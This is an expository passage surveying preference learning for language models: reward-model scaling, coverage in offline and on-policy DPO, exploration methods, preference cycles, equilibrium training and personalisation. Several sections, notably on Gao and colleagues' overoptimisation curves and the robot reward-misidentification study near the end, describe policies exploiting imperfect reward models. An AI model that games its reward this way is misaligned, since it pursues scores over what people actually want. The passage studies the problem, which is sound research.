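In the accompanying experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the gold standard, labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters then trained on between 600 comparisons (from two prompts) and 300,000 (from all the prompts). Each trained model picked the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N going up to 8,192. Its result was the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

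For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N with the exponential formula for the best policy, applied to the same sampled responses. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest model, however, √(log M) did not fit significantly better than log M, which explained 99.0% without noise, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for the exact formula.

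These percentages suggest that larger reward models made more of their gains early. The share explained by a straight line fell from 57.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 47.6% for the 4-billion-parameter one, as it would if the curve rose steeply and then flattened. The percentages describe only the shape of the curve, so they cannot show whether a larger model gained more from the same comparisons.

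Models with more data also trained for longer. Each update used 600 comparisons and each model passed through its data once, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Some of the early rise may come from this longer training.

The independence assumption fails in this experiment. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so the gold model had compared none of the million or so responses that the reward models scored. If rewards had been independent, step 2 of the proof would have applied to all of these responses and the average gain would have been zero. The whole measured gain came from similarities between judged and unjudged responses, which the mathematical model leaves out even though it predicts the shape of the curve. The paper describes p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts, but in the proof p counts judged responses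 that become candidates again, which never happened here.

The data limit can be far too low if responses resemble one another. When the true reward is linear in known features, as in the first simulation by Song and colleagues, a model trained on enough comparisons can rank any number of unjudged responses, and further gains depend on K. The limit of σ√(2K) still holds, because its proof uses only the distribution of each response's reward and the fact that the reference policy is independent of the rewards. Real reward models lie somewhere between this linear case and one in which responses are unrelated.

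The normal distribution is also only an approximation. For four test prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores had a longer tail for bad responses than for good ones.

### Sampling once or after every update

The ceiling applies to pairs fixed in advance. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse what changes when each batch of pairs comes from the latest policy.

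Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the better one's reward is 1.5 higher. The reference policy produces the better response once in 10,000 samples. With β at 0.163, the best policy produces it half the time. A pair is informative only if it contains both responses, which happens about once in 5,000 pairs from the reference policy and once in 2 pairs from the best policy.

The ratio of these two rates, 2,500, is Kim and colleagues' coverage coefficient C. In general, C is the largest ratio, across all combinations of features, of a combination's variance under the best policy to its variance under the sampling policy. Unlike the coefficients based on probability ratios, it measures how informative the samples are about the features.

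Kim and colleagues prove that when all n pairs come from the reference policy, no method can reduce the worst-case error in the policy's parameters below the order of √(C/n). Reducing this error to ε therefore takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons.

On-policy DPO draws a batch of pairs from the current policy, has people judge them, refits the policy and repeats. Apart from factors for the number of features and some logarithms, the total number of comparisons it needs is of the order of

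the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

Here R is a limit on the distance between the best policy's parameters and the reference policy's, and it is about 9.2 in the example. For an error of 0.05, ignoring all constants, the number of comparisons is on the order of 1 million for offline learning and about 34,000 for on-policy learning.

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, referring to the factor multiplying C, which is 1/ε² offline and log(R/ε) on-policy. The totals differ less because the on-policy method must also average out noisy judgements, which adds R²/ε² to its total. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the offline total to the on-policy total approaches C/R², or about 30 in the example.

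The first batch has to be large, but the estimate from it can be rough. If people judge 50,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 10 are informative. The standard error of the estimated reward gap after 10 informative judgements is about 0.8. Even if the estimate is too low by that amount, the updated policy produces the better response about 0.6% of the time, roughly 64 times as often as before. Another 50,000 pairs, drawn from the updated policy, would contain about 640 informative ones. A dataset drawn only from the reference policy would need 3.2 million pairs to contain as many.

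Each further update moves the policy closer to the best one, and coverage improves very quickly on the way:

| Chance that the policy produces the better response | Share of pairs that are informative | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 25 |
| 12% | 21% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

The general proof follows the same loop. The squared error after a round is proportional to the current policy's coverage coefficient divided by the batch size. A smaller error gives the next policy better coverage, which reduces the error in the following round. If the first batch is large enough to start this process, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until noise in the judgements becomes the main limit. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage worsens with distance, the middle batches can be much smaller. Developers would then collect most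 of their judgements at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when they want precision.

These results assume that the reward is exactly linear in the features and that judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is not linear in the features, collecting more comparisons cannot remove the resulting representation error.

The form of an offline bound also depends on what ε measures. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that on the order of 1/ε comparisons can be enough offline, where ε is the policy's shortfall from the best policy. Near the best policy, this shortfall grows with the square of the parameter error. A parameter error of 0.05 therefore gives a shortfall on the order of 0.0025, so the two rates are compatible.

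*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes a practical difficulty with pessimistic methods, which need coverage of only one good policy. Their penalty must allow for representation error, so the learner must know a useful upper limit on that error in advance. A worst-case limit may make the penalty too crude to help.

### Choosing half the pairs in advance

Kim and colleagues also give a method that takes only two rounds and needs a number of comparisons that does not depend on C. In each round, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed design. The design is a distribution over prompts and responses, chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction about a response. It depends only on the features, so developers can compute it and draw its half of the pairs before training.

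In the two-response example, the design would produce each response half the time, so half its pairs would be informative from the start. The first round gives a good estimate of the reward gap, and the resulting policy has good coverage. The second round uses samples from that policy to refine the estimate where precision matters for the best policy. For d features, each batch needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

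This method can ask people about a response that the current policy almost never produces. But to compute the design, developers need the features of every possible response to every prompt. This is easy when each prompt has only two possible responses, but impossible when a response can be any text a language model could write. Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid a separate calculation for every prompt. They tested on-policy training, but not this design, on language models.

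### On-policy training in practice

In one experiment, Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, summarised Reddit posts, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of the summaries. On-policy DPO generated new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version trained five times on the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, the on-policy version improved quickly, while the offline one levelled off and even got worse after its first pass. But the on-policy version also had about five times as many labelled pairs. The experiment therefore shows that fresh pairs are better than repeated ones, but not whether the advantage came from better coverage or from more labels.

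The other experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. Before this training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0%. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Offline DPO did better on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%). A reward model again supplied the labels. Human labellers would have made each extra round slower and more expensive.

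On-policy sampling can also over-optimise the reward if the reference policy changes between rounds. REBEL, an earlier method, fits the policy to differences in reward and measures each round's changes from the previous policy, so every round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β). After five rounds the factor is exp(5r/β), which pushes the policy towards a single highest-scoring response. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant by Kim and colleagues, which subtracts what the policy learned in earlier rounds, rose to 44.1%.

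Because these methods learn from numerical scores, they also avoid the noise in win-or-loss outcomes. Kim and colleagues prove that with such scores, the error due to limited data falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The reward model's error remains, so the scores speed up learning from an existing reward model but cannot replace judgements it was never trained on.

### When the starting policy almost never produces the good response

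On-policy sampling works only if the first batch contains some informative pairs. In the two-response example, 2,000 pairs have about a one in three chance of including at least one. Without one, the judgements give no reason to produce the better response more often.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how severe this problem can be, also with two responses. When β is below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy from which online DPO, with one new comparison per round, can fail for up to ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds with β at 0.01 and 36 billion with β at 0.005. With at least some fixed probability, every policy it produces in those rounds scores at least 0.125 below the best one on average reward minus the KL penalty. A smaller β lets the best policy rely on responses that are rarer under the reference policy, so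 online DPO takes longer to come across them. The result also covers offline DPO and versions that collect larger batches.

All these methods explore passively, relying on the policy to produce new responses by chance. XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, explores deliberately. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which shifts probability to others. Each comparison is then between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The result either identifies a good unfamiliar response or corrects the policy's overestimate of a bad one.

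XPO's guarantee replaces the reference policy's coverage with the coverage of the best possible sampling distribution. In the two-response example, a sampler that produces each response half the time has a coefficient of at most 2, however rare the better response is under the reference policy. The number of comparisons grows polynomially with this coefficient and does not grow exponentially with 1/β. But the guarantee requires minimising the new loss exactly, and no efficient method is known for doing this in general.

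Kim and colleagues overgeneralize when they describe this kind of exponential bound as a limit on any learner that starts from the reference policy. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that poor coverage forces a method to draw many responses from the model but doesn't necessarily require many judgements of those responses.

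The lower bound comes from a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. Unless a method judges at least an eighth of all possible responses, it has two ways to find the good one. It can draw from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes a number of draws roughly equal to the coverage coefficient. Or it can search for policy parameters that make the response likely, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features.

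Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses but requests few judgements:

1. It draws pairs from the reference policy and computes the difference between each pair's features.
2. If earlier pairs already cover that difference well, it discards the pair without asking for a judgement. Otherwise it requests one and adds the pair to its collection.
3. It fits a linear reward to the judged pairs, then draws further responses in proportion to the reference policy's probability times exp(score/β). It ignores scores that depend on poorly covered differences in features.
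4. It requests judgements of these new responses and refits the reward.

If the better response appears on average once in 10,000 draws, 30,000 draws will include it about 95% of the time. Most of the other pairs will resemble pairs people have already judged, so the algorithm can skip them. For small ε, the number of judgements is of the order of d²/ε, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on β and the range of rewards. C affects only the number of draws. Foster and colleagues use numerical rewards as feedback, but note that their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

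The method reduces the number of judgements by using more computation and by assuming that the features distinguish rare responses from common ones. If a rare response has the same features as a common one, the algorithm will discard it as already covered. The worst-case guarantee is also of little use for a realistic labelling budget, since a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 features (d), which makes d² about 17 million. Because the guarantee grows with d, a model with more features may need more judgements even if it represents preferences better.

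Foster and colleagues also show that changing only the training loss, as XPO does, cannot always make it possible to learn from few judgements in a manageable running time. Exploring a response piece by piece can reduce the number of draws, because the relevant coefficient then applies to individual tokens instead of multiplying over the whole response. This requires the extra assumption that the best policy has a simple form at every token, which may not hold for real preferences.

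### Adding new comparisons to old ones

Developers usually have some offline comparisons before they begin on-policy collection. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines these with new comparisons and an exploration term like XPO's. This method differs from the similarly named HyPO, Song and colleagues' modification of DPO, which collects no new judgements.

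For linear rewards with d features, purely offline and purely online methods have a proven worst-case shortfall of at least the order of √(d²/n) after n comparisons. The hybrid method, which adds T new comparisons to the offline data, has a shortfall of at most the order of √(d × h/T), ignoring logarithms and factors for the range of rewards. Here h is the number of independent directions among the features that the offline data cover poorly. With 100 features and 4 poorly covered directions, the hybrid bound is five times smaller than when all 100 are poorly covered, so about one twenty-fifth as many new comparisons would give the same bound.

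The offline data can help even if they contain no good responses. Comparisons between mediocre answers can show how much people value accuracy or detail, which leaves fewer directions to explore. The advantage over offline learning is less certain, because the offline lower bound applies to the worst-case dataset. A dataset that covers 96 of 100 directions might also let an offline method do better than that bound.

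Bose and colleagues tested their hybrid method on a simulated problem with 500 responses and 100 features. They gave it 500 offline pairs from the reference policy, too few for offline methods to learn a good policy. With the same total number of comparisons, the hybrid method came closer to the best policy than the offline or online methods. The simulation gave every method the correct features, so it did not test whether offline comparisons help when the features leave out something people care about.

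## When the form of the reward model is the limit

The guarantees so far, including the guarantee that a finite alignment dimension ensures learning, assume that people's judgements follow some reward function the model can represent. When that assumption is false, some error remains no matter how many comparisons people make.

### A cycle that no score can fit

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The scores would therefore have to satisfy

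r(A) − r(B) = 0.405, r(B) − r(C) = 0.405, r(C) − r(A) = 0.405

The left-hand sides always sum to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand sides sum to 1.216, so no scores satisfy all three equations. A huge network that outputs one number per response cannot fit these equations better than a table of three numbers.

If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Its average loss is 0.693, against 0.673 for a model that predicts the true 60%, and more data do not reduce this difference of 0.020. A model that ranks the responses agrees with the majority on at most two of the three pairs, so it correctly predicts at most 53% of individual judgements, when 60% is possible.

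If people skip one pair, the choice of pair determines which response ranks first. Without the comparison of C and A, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly, rank A first, and predict that A beats C 69% of the time, but A actually wins 40% of the time. Leaving out the comparison of A and B instead puts B first, and leaving out B and C puts C first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, more generally, when no score fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy produced the compared responses, even with unlimited data.

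Scores can also fail to fit people's preferences when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. Scores that fit the first two rates predict that A beats C 90% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce all the win rates if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Otherwise, the best fit can even reverse the ranking that people would give after careful thought.

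### Consistent people, circular majorities

Psychologists have long debated whether individuals have circular preferences, but a population can have them even if none of its members does. Suppose a population consists of three equally large groups that rank the responses differently. Each person's judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and their rewards for adjacent responses in their ranking differ by 2.12.

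| Group and its ranking | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A, B, C | 89% | 89% | 1% |
| 2: B, C, A | 1% | 89% | 89% |
| 3: C, A, B | 89% | 1% | 89% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Pooling the judgements produces the 60% cycle, although a single score per response describes every individual perfectly.

If three annotators each rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18 (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that the chance of finding no cycle among n responses is at most about (17/18)^(n/3). This bound is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. But real annotators don't rank at random, and a weak cycle does little harm. If each response in a cycle beats the next 51% of the time, the best single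 score has an excess loss of only 0.0002 on those pairs. The probability of a cycle is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy a reward model loses.

### What richer features can fix

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's error exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The excess loss is the model's average loss minus the average loss from predicting every pooled win rate exactly. Embedding loss arises when different responses have the same features. If pairs with identical features are grouped together, embedding loss is the average KL divergence of the true win rates from their group averages. Agreement cost is the average KL divergence of the group averages from the model's predictions. It is positive when no scores can reproduce the group averages.

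In the 60% cycle, suppose the features do not distinguish A from C. The model must then predict the same win rate against B for both, although A beats B 60% of the time and C beats B 40% of the time. Equal scores reproduce the 50% average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.020. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.020.

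Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost, assuming that the model's predictions are no more extreme than the group averages. For a single cycle, the bound is κC²/18, where C is the sum of the log-odds around the cycle and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its win rates p. For the 60% cycle, the bound is 0.0197, very close to the true agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues measured embedding loss and agreement cost on simulated annotators, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. For the real data, they used two small pretrained text encoders and varied the number of feature dimensions the reward model could use. As that number grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number, which they take as evidence that richer features can make a reward model worse overall.

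The split alone does not support that conclusion. A model with richer features can reproduce every score of the coarser model without using the extra features, so its lowest achievable loss cannot be higher. In the cycle, the total stays at 0.020. The intermediate minimum may come from how the experiment fitted the scores, for instance if gradient descent stopped short of the best fit. In the DPO version, the policy was fixed rather than refitted for each set of features. Richer features therefore can't remove the error that comes from a cycle, but they need not increase the total.

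Embedding loss can be large when a reward uses only written criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from real decisions such as paper acceptances, merged code and reader votes. They compared models restricted to programs and written rubrics with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained directly on the texts and judgements. By their estimate, people's shared preferences are at least 85% articulable in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A more expressive model reduces the error here because a rubric-based reward cannot distinguish two stories with identical rubric scores, however many readers have judged them.

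### Scoring pairs instead of single responses

A pairwise preference model takes two responses to a prompt and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. It can represent the 60% cycle exactly, because its three predictions need not agree with a ranking. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 evaluations, instead of the 16 a reward model needs. The general preference model, an earlier design, avoids the extra evaluations by computing a list of numbers once for each response, then combining two lists so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result.

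Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in that design. At any fixed list length, it cannot represent some cycles together with another response that beats every member of the cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, and a high enough score lets the dominant response beat all the others. On artificial preferences that combined a cycle with a dominant response, models first learned to recognise the dominant response, raising accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle, raising it towards 100%. But a general preference model with two numbers per response never learned the cycle.

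The hybrid gained much less on ordinary preference data. Huang and colleagues trained models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. Accuracy was 55.9% for a single score and 57.6% for the hybrid with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the base model, and 70.1% and 71.0% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Small design changes had effects of similar size. Removing a constraint meant to stabilise a larger version of the hybrid raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%. Preferences for a correct answer over incorrect ones are also unlikely to form cycles, so these results don't show how much cycles matter in open-ended conversation.

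Giving up the single score removes one kind of error but requires data on more pairs of responses, because a pairwise model without shared features cannot infer how A fares against C from comparisons of each with B. For 34 responses, a single-score model must learn 33 independent gaps between scores, while the pairwise model must learn 561 separate probabilities. Munos and colleagues argue that an ideal pairwise model does not depend on which responses people compared, but they acknowledge that this holds only with perfect representation and unlimited data.

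### Training towards an equilibrium

In a cycle no response is best, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce a response and the policy with the preferred response wins. In the 60% cycle, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, because a policy that always gave the same response would lose to one of the others 60% of the time. If preferences follow a single score, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises that score.

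Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also more stable. In one of their examples, three groups of almost equal size produce a preference cycle among three responses, with win rates near two thirds. When one group's share rises from 32.3% to 34.3%, a policy that maximises the fitted reward switches from always producing one response to always producing another. The equilibrium policy produces all three about equally often at either share. However, the abrupt switch occurs only without a KL penalty. The fitted rewards differ by only about 0.02, so with a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces each response equally often, the best policy produces them about 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

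Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single policy can find the equilibrium by playing against itself:

1. The policy produces several responses to the same prompt.
2. A person or a preference model compares them in pairs.
3. Each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. The policy shifts towards the responses that won more often, and the process repeats.

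If the policy produces A too often, C, which beats A, wins more often and becomes more likely. That then favours B, which beats C. The average of the policies over time approaches the equilibrium. On simulated movement tasks with circular preferences, this method found the equilibrium mixture, whereas training on a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the best equilibrium-trained policy won 59.8% of comparisons with a standard RLHF policy, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. They caution that this doesn't establish an advantage, because the two policies trained on different models of preference.

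Self-play needs comparisons of the current policy's own responses in every round. If a pairwise model fitted to old data supplies them, the coverage of that data becomes the limit. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that a pairwise model needs greater coverage than a single score does. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, pessimistic methods only need comparisons that cover one good policy. For general preferences this is not enough, even if the learner only has to decide which of two known preference models is true. *REBEL* (2024) explains that this is because an equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. The learner therefore needs to know how its responses compare with ones it would never produce itself.

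### A separate reward for each person

When a cycle comes from pooling, mixing responses at random is a poor remedy. In the three-group example, the equilibrium policy gives people their favourite response a third of the time, but a policy that took each person's group as an input could always do so. A separate reward for each group also predicts 92% of the judgements, compared with at most 53% for a single score and 60% for a pairwise model.

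Pooling can also fail people even when a single score fits the pooled data perfectly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful qualifications. A reward gap of 0.405 reproduces that split exactly. But if the reference policy produces both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy gives direct responses 98% of the time. No test of fit on the pooled judgements would detect that the minority rarely get the responses they prefer.

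Gârbacea argues that language models should therefore learn individual preferences for matters such as tone, length and technical depth, while standards of accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. One argument concerns coverage, since even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, far too few to represent billions of users and their circumstances. That figure is based on the InstructGPT paper of 2022, and Spangher and colleagues gathered far more by using decisions people had already made. However, those decisions concern texts already published or submitted, not the responses a policy will produce.

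The same shortage is an objection to personalisation. If 100,000 users provide 300,000 judgements, that is an average of three each. Gârbacea replies that a model can adapt to a new user from a few examples, especially if it selects the questions well. This works only if people's preferences have much in common. A common design learns one set of features from everyone's judgements and a short list of weights for each user.

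Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that this design needs annotators whose weights vary in enough directions to reveal every difference in the features that could change someone's best response. This is also a coverage condition, but it applies to people as well as responses. If nearly everyone weighs accuracy and detail in the same proportion, more judgements from them reveal little about how the two qualities differ. When the condition holds, the total shortfall from online learning stays bounded however long learning continues. Otherwise, it grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of methods. The proof assumes a fixed set of users and a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best.

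The form of the data matters too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden groups of annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second in the divided population. Several comparisons from each person would also distinguish them, provided the data records who made each one.

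Evidence that personalisation helps in practice is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on one benchmark of personalised tasks, but Kang notes that other researchers found non-personalised models often did as well or better. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tests this more directly by predicting each user's held-out judgements, first with that user's own reward and then with other users' rewards. The difference in accuracy measures how much using the person's own reward improves the predictions.

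### Finding out which limit applies

A developer can distinguish most of these causes with two sets of held-out comparisons. The matched set comes from the same prompts, response sources and annotators as the training data. The new set contains kinds of responses that are missing from the training data.

1. Train the reward model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons, and plot its error on the matched set. If the error is still falling, more comparisons of the same kind will help.
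2. If the error has levelled off, have several people judge the same pairs to find out how much of it is label noise. When two annotators agree 73% of the time, as in the InstructGPT project, even a perfect model of the pooled preferences can predict only between 73% and 84% of single judgements. The ceiling is 84% if every pair is equally contentious and 73% if some pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses.
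3. If the model remains clearly below the ceiling, suspect its form, and change one thing at a time. An improvement from a larger or better pretrained model suggests that the old features missed something. An improvement from a pairwise model suggests that a single score is too restrictive. If information about the annotator helps, the problem is pooling.
4. If the error is low on the matched set and high on the new set, suspect coverage. Collect judgements of the new kinds of response and retrain.

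The last step also exposes restrictions in the model that could not be tested on the original data, such as the linear model's false assumption about the padded response. If the error on the new responses stays high after retraining, or the error on the old ones rises, the form of the model is the problem after all.

Developers can also test for cycles directly, but this takes many judgements. In a 60% cycle of three responses, 100 judgements of each pair (300 in total) give the summed log-odds a standard error of about 0.35, so the true sum of 1.22 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether any set of scores could have produced a whole dataset of comparisons.

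A reward model can pass all these tests and still be wrong if annotators share a bad habit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who fall back on defaults, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, when they aren't paying full attention. A single score can fit such a default perfectly if it is consistent. The comparisons alone can't distinguish the default from what people would prefer after careful thought, so neither a larger model nor more judgements made in the same way would correct the error.

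## Experiments that vary model size and the amount of preference data

An experimenter can train a larger reward model on the same comparisons, or the same reward model on more comparisons, and see which helps. The answer depends on whether they measure accuracy on held-out comparisons, which barely reflects coverage error, or the quality of responses after optimisation. Measuring quality requires a round of training or sampling and a judge the experimenter trusts.

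### Doubling the data and doubling the model

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, doubling the model size improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single human labeller.

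The larger model also did better on specially constructed pairs. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time and the larger model 97.2%.

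So for pairs like these, using a larger model did substitute for collecting more judgements. But the larger reward models started from larger pretrained language models, which had probably learned better features, so the 1.8% is not the effect of expressive power alone.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until summaries with higher predicted quality were actually worse. They used only one reward model, so the experiment can't show whether more parameters or more comparisons would have postponed the decline.

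### How size and data change overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues could answer that question because their gold reward model supplied judgements at no cost. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score R followed

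best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast optimisation initially improves true quality, and β how fast the improvement diminishes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

True quality peaks where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. A modest change in β can have a large effect. With α at 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises its gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

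β fell smoothly as reward models grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so extra parameters helped only by lowering β.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring responses then favors those with positive noise, and a response that scores 2 units above average is on average only 1 unit better. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as responses become less like those in the training data. Gao and colleagues think this change is mainly responsible for β.

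On that reading, larger reward models extrapolated better from the same comparisons, which is some of the strongest evidence that adding parameters can make up for missing judgements. However, the gold model has the same architecture as the reward models, so the larger ones may only have come closer to how a GPT-3 model extrapolates, not to how people would judge the same responses.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation in a reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with size. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues tried every combination of size and data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, no reward model of any size did much better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start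 improving, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal findings contradict this.

They also checked whether the models with little data had trained for too few steps. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as four passes through 2,000, brought it to 0.655. Repeating the same comparisons therefore did not make up for having fewer of them.

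One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 12-million-parameter reward model ranked "A sponge" highest among ten candidate answers, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred candidates, it ranked a description of a tornado highest, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts don't follow the average curve closely.

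Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss produce equally good responses under best-of-1,000, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Best-of-1,000 is a favourable case, because it selects among responses from the initial policy, and the training comparisons were between responses of the same kind. If the result also held in less favourable cases, developers could decide whether to add parameters or comparisons by looking only at held-out loss.

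*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' account of β.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much fresh comparisons would help. Suppose people judge new responses in k rounds, each round covers an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same. The final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Because β is larger for small reward models, fresh comparisons should help them most. The formula must break down for very large k, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

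### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Held-out accuracy was a much worse guide in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), a study of simulated robots. A robot had to reach a target with its arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch a person's itch, and each task had a known true reward. The researchers recorded movements by a well-trained policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and used the true reward to pick the better movement in each pair. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons, then trained a new policy to maximise the network's score.

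| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9% accurate, 4% success | 96.2% accurate, 5% success | 96.6% accurate, 10% success | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1% accurate, 6% success | 96.0% accurate, 44% success | 97.6% accurate, 60% success | 99% |
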